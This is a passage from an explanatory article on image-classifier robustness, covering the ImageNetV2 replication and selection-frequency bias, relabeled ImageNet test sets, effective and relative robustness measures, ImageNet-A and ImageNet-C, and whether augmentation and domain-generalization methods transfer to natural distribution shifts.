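A large distribution gap was surprising because Recht and colleagues had matched ImageNet's procedure closely, but accuracy depended heavily on how often workers had selected the images. The researchers made two more test sets from the same pool of correctly labeled Flickr photographs. On the ten images of each class that workers selected most often, models averaged 2.1 points higher than on the old test set. On images that at least 70% of workers had selected, models averaged 3.2 points lower, and on ImageNetV2 they averaged 11.8 points lower. The 14-point range across these three test sets is about as wide as the range among all the post-AlexNet networks the study tested.

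The size of the drop therefore depends on whether the researchers really matched the selection frequencies. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue that the frequencies didn't match, and explain why with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone who wants fair coins that match the rigged ones flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. The fair coins they keep will still land tails in about half of future flips.

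Selection frequencies measured with ten workers are noisy in the same way. ImageNet's images had already passed a strict filter, whereas the Flickr candidates were of mixed quality. If seven workers in ten click on both a candidate and an ImageNet image, the candidate is more likely to have scored that high by chance, and its true selection frequency is probably lower. In the simplest version of the argument, a new test set built with *n* workers per image has ImageNet's selection frequencies for a fraction *n*/(*n* + *c*) of its images and the raw Flickr pool's for the rest. The constant *c* depends on how selection frequencies are spread, and is 4 in one of their illustrations. With ten workers, 29% of the new images would then have the selection frequencies of the raw pool.

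Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per image. Recht and colleagues had found averages of 71% for the old test set and 73% for the new one. The new measurement reversed the order, with 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. Both figures rose, probably because the second study paid workers more and hired only those with good records, so Engstrom and colleagues also looked for the bias in the original data. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as it should if noise is the cause.

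They then estimated what accuracy on ImageNetV2 would have been if the true selection frequencies had matched. The average drop shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5, and the slope fell from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09. Most of the drop therefore came from a distribution gap that the replication had accidentally introduced. The remaining 3.6 points include any effect of reuse, any other difference between the two sets of photographs, and any bias that the correction leaves out, such as bias from workers who click more readily than others. The correction also slightly weakens the argument from the slope. The margin of error now includes a slope of 0.92, which would mean that 8% of the gains came from reuse if the distribution gap is the same for all models.

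### Harder for whom?

Even if the ImageNetV2 images are harder for models, they may not be harder for people. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested this with five of its own authors. They studied ImageNet's 1,000 classes, practiced on images outside the test, and then labeled 1,000 images from the old test set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2 in random order. They could consult a labeling guide and 100 training images per class. Many photographs show more than one class, so to score people and models fairly, the team accepted any correct label.

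| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Best model (trained on a billion Instagram images) | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

All five people's accuracy changed by no more than one point on the new test set, while models lost 5 to 8 points. The people were a small and unusual group, and with 1,000 images per test set, each of their scores is uncertain by a point or two. Three of them had seen the test images during an earlier round of labeling, but the other two, D and E, hadn't, and their results look the same. Recht and colleagues found a similar pattern in their smaller CIFAR-10 study, where nine graduate students labeled the images that were hardest for models in each test set and did 0.8 points better on average on the new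 images.

This can be reconciled with the lower selection rates that Engstrom and colleagues found for the new images, because the two studies gave people different tasks. A Mechanical Turk worker skimming a grid of 48 pictures may pass over an odd-looking throne that a trained person would recognize after looking at it for half a minute. ImageNetV2 probably contains more atypical pictures, which barely lower a careful person's accuracy but lower the models' accuracy by several points. So the correction by Engstrom and colleagues explains the source of the drop but doesn't rule out a weakness in the models. Human accuracy also lies well above the line relating the models' accuracies on the two test sets, and effective robustness measures this kind of advantage.

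### Labels that models learn to imitate

A replication repeats the original labeling procedure, so it can't expose inflation that comes from the procedure itself. ImageNet's makers searched the web for a class and asked workers whether each result showed it. A photograph that turned up in a search for desks is labeled "desk" even if it also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, and a model that answers "monitor" is marked wrong.

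Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabeled the ImageNet validation set. They used a varied group of models to propose labels, kept the old label where all the models agreed with it, and had five people judge every proposal for the other 24,889 images. The new labels, called ReaL, allow several right answers per image. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, accuracy rose by similar amounts on both sets of labels, 19.7 points on the old and 20.1 on the new. From ResNet-50 to Noisy Student, the best single model in the study, it rose by 12.3 points on the old labels but only 7.6 on the new. Beyer and colleagues also fitted separate lines to the weaker and stronger halves of the models. Each additional point on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones in the weaker half and 0.51 in the stronger half.

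Part of this difference arises because the new labels are more lenient, so every model scores closer to 100% and has less room to improve. The difference is much smaller when measured as a percentage reduction in mistakes. Noisy Student makes 51% fewer mistakes than ResNet-50 by the old labels and 45% fewer by the new ones.

But Beyer and colleagues also have evidence that models learned biases specific to the labeling procedure. Most photographs labeled "desktop computer" also show a monitor and a keyboard. A model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the official one about 30% of the time, and Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time. Some of that gap could come from naming the most prominent object, so random choice may be too low a baseline. Stronger evidence is that training ResNet-50 for 900 passes over the data instead of 90 left its accuracy on the old labels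 at about 76% but lowered its accuracy on the new labels from 82.5% to 81.6%.

None of this requires test-set reuse. The training labels come from the same procedure, so a model can learn the procedure's quirks from those labels alone, as it can learn any other shortcut.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* reaches a similar conclusion with newer models. Seven trained annotators relabeled the validation set from scratch. They found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong, a third of the images showed more than one class, and 3.8% showed none. The table leaves out the images that showed none, and its final column covers single-class images whose official label is wrong.

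| Model | Old labels | New labels | New labels, where the old one was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 36.7% |
| SigLIP2 | 85.8% | 88.4% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |

EVA-02 and EfficientNetV2 were trained on ImageNet's labels, while SigLIP2 and GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, classify zero-shot. GPT-5.4 scores far below EVA-02 overall but ten points higher on images whose official label is wrong. This is what one would expect if models trained on ImageNet have learned to reproduce some of its mistakes. However, the annotators could see suggestions from multimodal language models during the final checks, which may have biased the new labels in favor of such models.

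ImageNetV2 has wrong labels as well. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* estimates that at least 436 of its 10,000 labels are wrong, based on how often GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP2 agree with each other but not with the label. The estimate assumes that the two models are as accurate on the new photographs as on the old ones, which is the point in dispute. Even if the estimate is right, a minimum of 4% is no reason to think that ImageNetV2's labels are worse than ImageNet's, or that they caused the drop in accuracy.

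As accuracy rises, bad labels account for a larger share of the remaining errors. *When does dough become a bagel?* reviewed the remaining apparent mistakes of top models on ImageNet and found that nearly half were not mistakes, though 40% were obvious errors. Collecting the images that models fail on is therefore a risky way to build a harder test. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% to 44% of the images in one such collection, ImageNet-Hard, are mislabeled.

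### Scores, gains and rankings

Reuse was at most a minor problem for absolute scores. The corrected ImageNet drop could include a few points of inflation from reuse, and the experiment with CIFAR-10's training set found no sign of any. The larger problem is that ImageNet's makers kept only pictures that most workers recognized at a glance. Scores on such pictures overestimate accuracy on photographs that are even slightly less typical, and would have done so even if every model had been tested only once.

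Almost all of the gains up to about 2018 carried over to new photographs. The gains among the strongest models of 2020 are less reliable, because some of the improvement came from predicting which of several correct labels ImageNet would use. That share is above zero whether one counts percentage points or the proportion of mistakes removed, but its size depends on the measure.

Rankings held up best. In the ImageNet replication, the first-place model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but only 0.4 points had separated them on the old test set. AlexNet was 64th on both test sets. With the labels of Beyer and colleagues, models changed places only if their old scores were within about half a point. Rankings are less reliable between models that learned from ImageNet's labels and models that didn't. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, SigLIP2 trails EfficientNetV2 by 1.3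 points on the old labels and leads it by 0.2 on the new ones.

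## How can robustness be separated from accuracy?

In the replications, the models that scored highest on the original test sets usually scored highest on the new ones too. A good result on a shifted test set is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may be unusually robust to the change in the data or may just be more accurate in general.

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the in-distribution test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B would rank first on a leaderboard for either test set, but its accuracy falls 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for A. Taori and colleagues therefore call A more robust.

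Comparing drops happens to work for A and B, but it fails as a general measure because ordinary models tend to lose fewer points as they become more accurate. In the CIFAR-10 replication, the old random-features method lost about four times as many points as the best network from the same increase in difficulty. Ranking the two by their drops would credit the network with robustness when it was only more accurate. A fairer comparison starts from the drop expected at each level of accuracy.

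### Effective robustness and the baseline line

Let acc₁(*f*) be the accuracy of model *f* on the in-distribution test set and acc₂(*f*) its accuracy on the shifted one. Let β(*x*) be the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model whose in-distribution accuracy is *x*. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*)).

An ordinary model has a ρ of about zero, however accurate it is. A positive ρ means the model keeps more of its accuracy under distribution shift than other models of similar accuracy.

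The function β comes from data. Taori and colleagues took models trained on the standard ImageNet training set with no special measure for robustness, and ran each one on both test sets. They then converted every accuracy *a* to

logit(*a*) = ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)),

which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and fitted a straight line to the converted values. Converting that line back to percentages gives the baseline line, which is slightly curved.

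Suppose the fitted line is logit(acc₂) = logit(acc₁) − 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 from the log odds multiplies the odds by about 0.55. Model A is right four times for every mistake on the old images, so its odds are 4. The line predicts that they fall to about 2.2 on the new images, which is 68.7% accuracy. Model B's odds fall from 9 to about 4.9, or 83.2% accuracy.

| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
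|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 68.7% | +6.3 |
| B | 90% | 76% | 83.2% | −7.2 |

This invented line is close to a real one. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) fits logit(acc₂) = 0.9225 · logit(acc₁) − 0.4896 for ImageNet and ImageNetV2, which predicts 68.8% for A and 82.3% for B. A and B are far less realistic, because the largest deviation from the ImageNetV2 line that Taori and colleagues list for any model is 2.1 points.

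The conversion to logits matters because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%. The straight line fitted to the CIFAR-10 replication in percentages predicts a negative score on the new images for any model that scores below 43% on the old ones. When Andreassen and colleagues compared scales for ImageNet, a straight line accounted for 98.4% of the variation in the models' new scores in percentages and 99.6% in logits.

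Some researchers instead divide shifted accuracy by in-distribution accuracy. Like comparing drops, this ratio favors accurate models. On the invented line, an ordinary model at 80% keeps 86% of its accuracy and an ordinary model at 90% keeps 92%. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, calls this ratio "effective robustness" and warns readers that the name has another meaning. Among the study's networks that had learned to copy another network's attention maps, the ratio rose steeply with longer training, but effective robustness as Taori and colleagues define it fell.

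### Relative robustness

Effective robustness can rise while a model gets worse. Suppose an ordinary model has 80% in-distribution accuracy and 68.7% shifted accuracy, and someone retrains it with a method meant to make it robust. The new version scores 65% in-distribution and 60% under shift. The invented line for ordinary models predicts only 50.5% shifted accuracy for a model at 65%, so the new version has an effective robustness (ρ) of +9.5 points, even though it is less accurate than the original on both test sets.

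Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure. If *f*′ is the model that results from applying an intervention to *f*, its relative robustness is

τ(*f*′) = acc₂(*f*′) − acc₂(*f*).

In the example, τ is −8.7 points, which shows the problem. But τ can't replace ρ, because any improvement in general accuracy also raises it. A larger network that moves along the line from 80% to 90% gains 14.5 points on the shifted test set but has a ρ of zero. Taori and colleagues count an intervention as useful for robustness only if both measures are positive.

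### The 2020 testbed

To find out whether any real models had positive scores, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, making about a billion predictions in total. They fitted the baseline lines to 78 standard models, from AlexNet to the much newer EfficientNets. The other models either had a robustness intervention or were trained on far more data. Most of the conditions were synthetic, but the main results concern seven natural shifts. When a shifted test set covered only some of ImageNet's classes, Taori and colleagues computed the in-distribution score on the same classes.

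Two of the seven were ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes how ObjectNet's makers crowd-sourced its photographs while controlling the background, object rotation and viewpoint, so a model can't rely on objects appearing in their usual place and position. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 categories, and 18,574 of the images are in categories shared with ImageNet. ObjectNet's license forbids tuning a model's parameters on it, which gives some protection against test-set reuse.

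Leading models scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that this comparison mixes two tasks, because many ObjectNet photographs show several objects in a cluttered scene and the models had to classify the whole picture instead of a box around the labeled object. Part of the drop may therefore come from models naming another object in the scene. Borji also raised doubts about the labels, but Taori and colleagues reply that Borji still found a substantial drop after allowing for these problems.

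Four more tests use two collections of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, with two for each. Both collections contain main frames, called anchors, and neighboring frames that look much the same to people. The first test compares accuracy on the anchors with accuracy on ImageNet photographs. The second measures how often a model changes its answer when the picture barely changes. It counts a model as correct only if it's right on the anchor and on every similar frame among up to 20 neighbors.

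On most of these test sets, ImageNet accuracy nearly determined accuracy under the shift. Among standard models, the baseline line accounted for practically all the variation on ImageNetV2, and for 95% on ObjectNet and on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchors. It accounted for only 83% on the YTBB-Robust anchors, probably because the categories there match ImageNet's poorly. Models trained on random subsets of ImageNet, as small as a thirty-second of the training set, were less accurate but had the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

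### Models above the line

Among models at least as accurate as a ResNet-50 (76% on ImageNet), the main exceptions were trained on much more data. These are some of Taori and colleagues' ImageNetV2 scores, with effective robustness in percentage points.

| Model | Extra training data | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet photographs from 11,000 classes | 76.2% | +2.09 |
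| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 85.1% | +1.54 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 300 million images held by Google | 88.3% | +1.11 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | 79.2% | −0.23 |
| BiT-M, a wide ResNet-101 | The full ImageNet database | 84.8% | −1.35 |

More data didn't guarantee a positive score, since two networks trained on the same 300 million images got different results, one positive and one slightly negative. The gains were also small. The baseline predicts that a model as accurate as Noisy Student will lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, and Noisy Student lost 7.5. The five people who labeled both test sets lost at most one point, so much smaller drops than the models showed are possible.

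Different models were the exceptions on the stricter video tests, and their results show why relative robustness is necessary. Versions of ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples, had an average effective robustness (ρ) of +4.3 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +3.9 on YTBB-Robust, far above anything on ImageNetV2. But their average relative robustness (τ) was −8.5 and −0.7. They changed their answers less often between similar frames, but they were wrong more often to begin with. Three of them scored 62%, 58% and 48% on ImageNet, compared with 76% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Noisy Student was the only model trained on extra data that combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness on these tests, at +2.4 and +7.4.

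Most other interventions did little on the natural shifts, even when they had worked on synthetic ones.

### Why ImageNet-A bends the curve

The seventh natural test set, ImageNet-A, doesn't fit a single line because of how its images were chosen. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded user-labeled photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and showed ten crops of each to two ResNet-50 networks. They removed a photograph if any crop was classified correctly, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed this filter. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear, which left 1,452, and picked 80 by hand. The finished set has 7,500 images, and they estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly. DenseNet-121, which wasn't used in the filtering, classified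 about 2% correctly.

Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, where chance is 0.5% because there are 200 classes. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

A simplified calculation explains the shape. Suppose a better model gets every photograph right that a weaker one does, and the filter removes exactly the photographs that ResNet-50 gets right, which would be 89% of the dragonflies. A weaker model that recognizes 80% of the original pool then scores zero, because the filter has removed every photograph it gets right. A stronger model that recognizes 92% of the pool gets 3 of every 11 remaining photographs right, or 27%. Each further percentage point on the original pool adds about nine points on the remaining photographs.

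Real models don't agree this closely, but Andreassen and colleagues confirmed that images have much the same order of difficulty for ordinary ImageNet models. A weaker model seldom correctly classifies an image that a stronger one gets wrong.

A single straight line would fit these results poorly because of the knee at ResNet-50's accuracy, so a model's distance from that line would be a poor measure of its robustness. Taori and colleagues fitted one line to the models below ResNet-50 and another to those above. If Hendrycks and colleagues had filtered the images with a different network, the knee would presumably have appeared at that network's accuracy. Fast progress on ImageNet-A is therefore weak evidence of growing robustness, since accuracy on it rises quickly once models are somewhat better than ResNet-50.

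### How much depends on the baseline

Effective robustness depends on the line it's measured from, and drawing that line involves several choices, including which models count as standard. Taori and colleagues classed networks trained with AutoAugment, which varies the training images automatically, as standard. They classed networks trained with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into each other, as having a robustness intervention. These networks could arguably be sorted differently. The choice hardly matters on ImageNetV2, where nearly all models lie close to the line, but it could matter on a test set with more scatter. Models trained on other data raise a harder problem, since ImageNet's test set isn't in-distribution for them.

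The choice of scale can noticeably change a model's effective robustness, even though it has little effect on the fit. For a model with Noisy Student's accuracy, the ImageNet replication's straight line, fitted in percentages, predicts about 78% on ImageNetV2, while the logit line predicts about 80%. Noisy Student's effective robustness would therefore be about 3 points if measured from the straight line, instead of 1.1. The logit line fits better and is the more sensible choice, but the most accurate standard model in the testbed reached only 84.7% on ImageNet. The baseline is an extrapolation above that accuracy, which is the range of the models people most want to compare.

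In the conference's published reviews of the paper by Taori and colleagues, one reviewer raised related doubts. The reviewer found it cumbersome to need hundreds of models to measure the robustness of one, saw no proof that a straight line in logits was the best baseline, and asked what researchers should do when a future test set doesn't fit a line. Another reviewer agreed that nobody had shown the line to be optimal but thought that a test set where it failed might be interesting for that reason, as ImageNet-A had been. Needing hundreds of models is a smaller worry now, because Taori and colleagues published their models, data and plotting code on the *imagenet testbed* website, and adding a new model takes a few lines of code.

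Taori and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline on other shifts might follow a different trend or depend on more than in-distribution accuracy, for example on a model's architecture. They don't say which model's accuracy to subtract when computing τ for an intervention that is a new architecture, an omission the first reviewer also pointed out. A modified ResNet-50 can obviously be compared with the original ResNet-50, but an entirely new design may have no original model to compare it with.

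### Weak models and high scores

Even with a good baseline, a high ρ is easier to get at some levels of accuracy than at others. On the invented line from earlier, a model that loses no accuracy on the shifted test set has a ρ of 14.8 points if its accuracy is 60%, but only 3.8 points if its accuracy is 95%, because the expected drop is smaller at higher accuracy. A table of ρ values can therefore make mediocre models look better than excellent ones. One remedy is to report the fraction of the expected drop that a model avoids. The ResNet-152 in the table above has nearly twice Noisy Student's ρ on ImageNetV2, but the two are much closer on this measure, since the ResNet-152 avoided about 17% of its expected drop and Noisy Student about 13%.

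Andreassen and colleagues found the same tension within single training runs. They fine-tuned networks already trained on a large dataset by continuing their training on ImageNet, and measured effective robustness (ρ) as they went. On ImageNetV2, ρ rose, peaked partway through and then fell to zero, while accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2 kept rising. Stopping at the peak would therefore produce a model less accurate on both datasets than one trained to the end. They tried several ways of preserving ρ to the end of training, including mixing the earlier training data back in, but none worked. On ObjectNet, some effective robustness remained at the end. They wrote in 2021 that no known model with high effective robustness was among the most accurate, and that the models with the best accuracy on shifted data had no effective robustness.

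The peak is still real. The best of the effectively robust models correctly classified 237, or about a tenth, of the ImageNet images that every ordinary model in the comparison got wrong. It had learned something the ordinary models hadn't, even though it was less accurate than the best of them. That could be useful to a researcher looking for new methods or to someone combining several models, but it isn't a reason to use the model alone.

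A user who has to pick one model for the shifted data should choose the one with the higher acc₂. Of the two models at the start, that is B, by one point, and A's greater robustness is irrelevant unless the data are likely to change again. Taori and colleagues agree that training more accurate models is clearly useful, and they introduced τ because effective robustness alone doesn't show that an intervention helps. They argue that when a new method raises accuracy on a shifted test set, researchers should find out whether it did more than raise accuracy in general.

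Ignoring that question can lead to wrong conclusions about what causes robustness. An earlier study by Gu and colleagues found a correlation of nearly 0.95 between a model's accuracy on images with altered colors and its stability across video frames, which suggests that training on altered colors would make models more stable. Taori and colleagues controlled for ordinary accuracy in their testbed and found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.5. The two studies also prepared their videos differently, so accuracy may not explain the whole discrepancy. But one network in the testbed, trained on images with altered color saturation, lost only 1 point when the saturation changed, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. It still lost 18 points across video frames, almost as many as the ordinary network, which lost 19.

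## Have methods built for robustness made models more robust?

Robustness tests are benchmarks too, and many have leaderboards. Researchers can raise a robustness score by fitting a model to the particular changes in the test, just as they can raise an ImageNet score by fitting the model to shortcuts. A high score is then weak evidence of how the model would handle other changes.

### ImageNet-C

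*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, one of the most widely used of these benchmarks. It consists of ImageNet's validation images altered in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. The alterations, called corruptions, include several kinds of noise and blur, simulated snow, frost and fog, changes in brightness and contrast, and heavy compression.

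Some corruptions do much more damage than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scale each one by how badly AlexNet does on it. Let *E*(*f*, *c*, *s*) be the error rate of model *f* on corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error is

CE(*f*, *c*) = Σₛ *E*(*f*, *c*, *s*) / Σₛ *E*(AlexNet, *c*, *s*),

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is its average over the 15 corruptions. An accurate model tends to have a low mCE even if corruption hurts it a lot. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each model's error on the unaltered images:

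relative CE(*f*, *c*) = Σₛ [*E*(*f*, *c*, *s*) − *E*(*f*, clean)] / Σₛ [*E*(AlexNet, *c*, *s*) − *E*(AlexNet, clean)].

On unaltered images, ResNet-50 has an error rate of 23.9% and AlexNet 43.5%. Suppose their average error rates in fog are 60% and 78%. ResNet-50's corruption error for fog is then 60/78, or 77%, which looks like a clear improvement. But fog raised ResNet-50's error rate by 36.1 percentage points and AlexNet's by 34.5, so ResNet-50's relative corruption error is 36.1/34.5, or 105%. The fog figures are invented, but ResNet-50's real corruption error and relative corruption error, averaged over all 15 corruptions, are almost the same as these.

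| Network | Error on unaltered images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that nearly all of the improvement in mean corruption error (mCE) came from better general accuracy. Comparing drops in accuracy works fairly well for corruptions this severe, though it can be misleading. A fall in log odds that takes ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 40% accuracy would take AlexNet from 56.5% to about 21%, so both would lose about 35 points. An ordinary network should therefore get a relative error of roughly 100%, meaning that its accuracy drops about as much as AlexNet's. DenseNet-121 and the ResNeXt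 networks did better, and DenseNet-121 even had a lower mCE than ResNet-50 despite making more mistakes on unaltered images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on the 15 corruptions, since this would make models look more robust than they are. They allowed training on other distortions.

### The dispute over transfer

Artificial corruptions are worth testing mainly if robustness to them carries over to natural shifts. Taori and colleagues checked this in their 2020 testbed, using effective robustness so that general accuracy wouldn't produce a correlation by itself. Among models with a robustness intervention or extra training data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial examples the correlation was −0.05, and results on the other natural shifts were similar. Some individual corruptions,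 such as Gaussian blur, were better predictors, but training on them didn't give models much effective robustness to new datasets.

However, the correlation with ImageNetV2 is weak evidence because almost every model was within about two points of the baseline line. Even a method that helped would have been hard to distinguish from the rest.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected ImageNet-R, a natural shift of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's makers had told annotators to exclude such pictures.

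"The Many Faces of Robustness" tested several kinds of data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. AugMix combines simple operations such as shifting an image and reducing its number of colors. DeepAugment, which the paper introduced, passes each image through a network that was built to compress or enlarge images and whose internal workings have been randomly altered. All but one of the networks in this table are versions of ResNet-50.

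| Network or training | Accuracy on ImageNet, same 200 classes | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| Pretrained on the full ImageNet database | 93.0% | 37.2% |
| AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 93.2% | 41.3% |

Combining DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. The gain remains after controlling for ordinary accuracy, since Taori and colleagues later measured the combination's effective robustness on ImageNet-R at 11.2 points.

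The larger network's gain is less convincing evidence of robustness. ResNet-152 beats ResNet-50 by 5.2 points on ImageNet-R and only 1.1 points on ordinary photographs, but the gains are closer in log odds, at 0.22 and 0.16. Any network that was similarly more accurate on ordinary photographs might therefore show much of the same improvement on ImageNet-R, although two networks aren't enough to establish how much improvement to expect.

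Adversarial training gave the smallest gap between the two test sets, but only because it lowered ordinary accuracy so much. The method isn't always harmful, though. Taori and colleagues found another adversarially trained network with 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 points of relative robustness on ImageNet-R, so it also beat the network it was derived from on that dataset.

Hendrycks and colleagues also found that every intervention that helped on ImageNet-C helped on 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. The interventions helped much less on two other natural shifts. One test used Google Street View pictures of shop fronts. A ResNet-50 trained on North American images had an error rate of 27.2% on new North American shops and 56.7% on French ones, and the best augmentation lowered the French figure only to 55.4%. The other test varied the size, visibility and viewpoint of clothes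 in fashion photographs. Hardly any method improved results on it by more than its gains on unshifted photographs would predict.

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of test sets. Augmentation changes texture and fine detail, which is also how a painting or a blurred picture differs from a sharp photograph, but it doesn't provide information about what French shops look like. Controlling for accuracy matters more for the claim about larger models than for the claim about augmentation. Hendrycks and colleagues refuted the general claim that synthetic methods can't help with natural shifts, but Taori and colleagues had made a narrower claim about the methods and natural test sets available at the time. The results also don't justify treating ImageNet-C as a general proxy for real-world robustness, since the gains didn't extend to the shop-front images.

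### Augmentations that resemble the test

Excluding the exact test corruptions from training may not be enough to keep a test fair. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) give an example in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. Overlaying several shifted copies of an image produces something that looks like motion blur. Networks trained on such images did much better on motion-blurred images, even though their training included no actual motion blur. Training with altered colors instead didn't help.

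To measure such resemblance, they used a trained network's internal features φ(*x*), the numbers it computes for image *x* just before choosing a class. They represented an alteration *t* by its average effect on those features,

*F*(*t*) = mean over *x* of [φ(*t*(*x*)) − φ(*x*)].

The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average *F* to the nearest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. This measure uses the nearest sample instead of the average because networks can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, error on a type of noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

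Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. The networks usually did better on corruptions that resembled the alterations used in training. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between error and distance from those alterations was above 0.6. Mintun and colleagues then made a test, ImageNet-C-bar, from ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for a network with ordinary training.

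| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over ordinary training, old and new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 and 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 and 9.4 points |

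ImageNet-C overstated the gain from every augmentation method tested, as each helped less on a new set of corruptions. It also misranked some methods. Patch Gaussian was level with AugMix on ImageNet-C but behind AutoAugment on the new corruptions. The new corruptions aren't simply harder, since several robust models that didn't rely mainly on augmentation had similar or lower error rates on them than on ImageNet-C. Broader augmentation methods kept more of their gains, about half in the case of DeepAugment and AugMix.

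This would also explain why researchers disagreed about transfer. If robustness carries over only between changes that look alike, a study's result depends on which natural and synthetic changes it compares. Mintun and colleagues point out that ImageNet-C has thousands of images but only 15 types of corruption, a tiny sample of what can happen to a photograph. They recommend holding out dissimilar corruptions for a final test. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for development don't suit this, because they resemble the other 15.

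### Training on several domains

Researchers can also collect training data from several sources, such as different hospitals or styles of picture, instead of altering the images from one. Each source is called a domain, and domain generalization means training on several domains to do well on a new one. Researchers hope the model will learn to use the features that work in all the training domains and ignore the rest.

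To make models more robust, CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's internal features. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors.

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of such methods, often with different networks and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with standard training in a common testbed called DomainBed. The study used seven datasets and held out each domain in turn. It tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and held-out domain, then repeated the process twice more, training 45,900 networks in all.

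In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, standard training averaged 67.0% on the held-out domains. The methods built for robustness averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%, so none beat it by a meaningful margin. On four datasets, standard training also beat the best results in the earlier literature. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning explain this, and they acknowledge that the same improvements might help some rival methods. Much of the field's apparent progress probably came from comparisons with a weak baseline.

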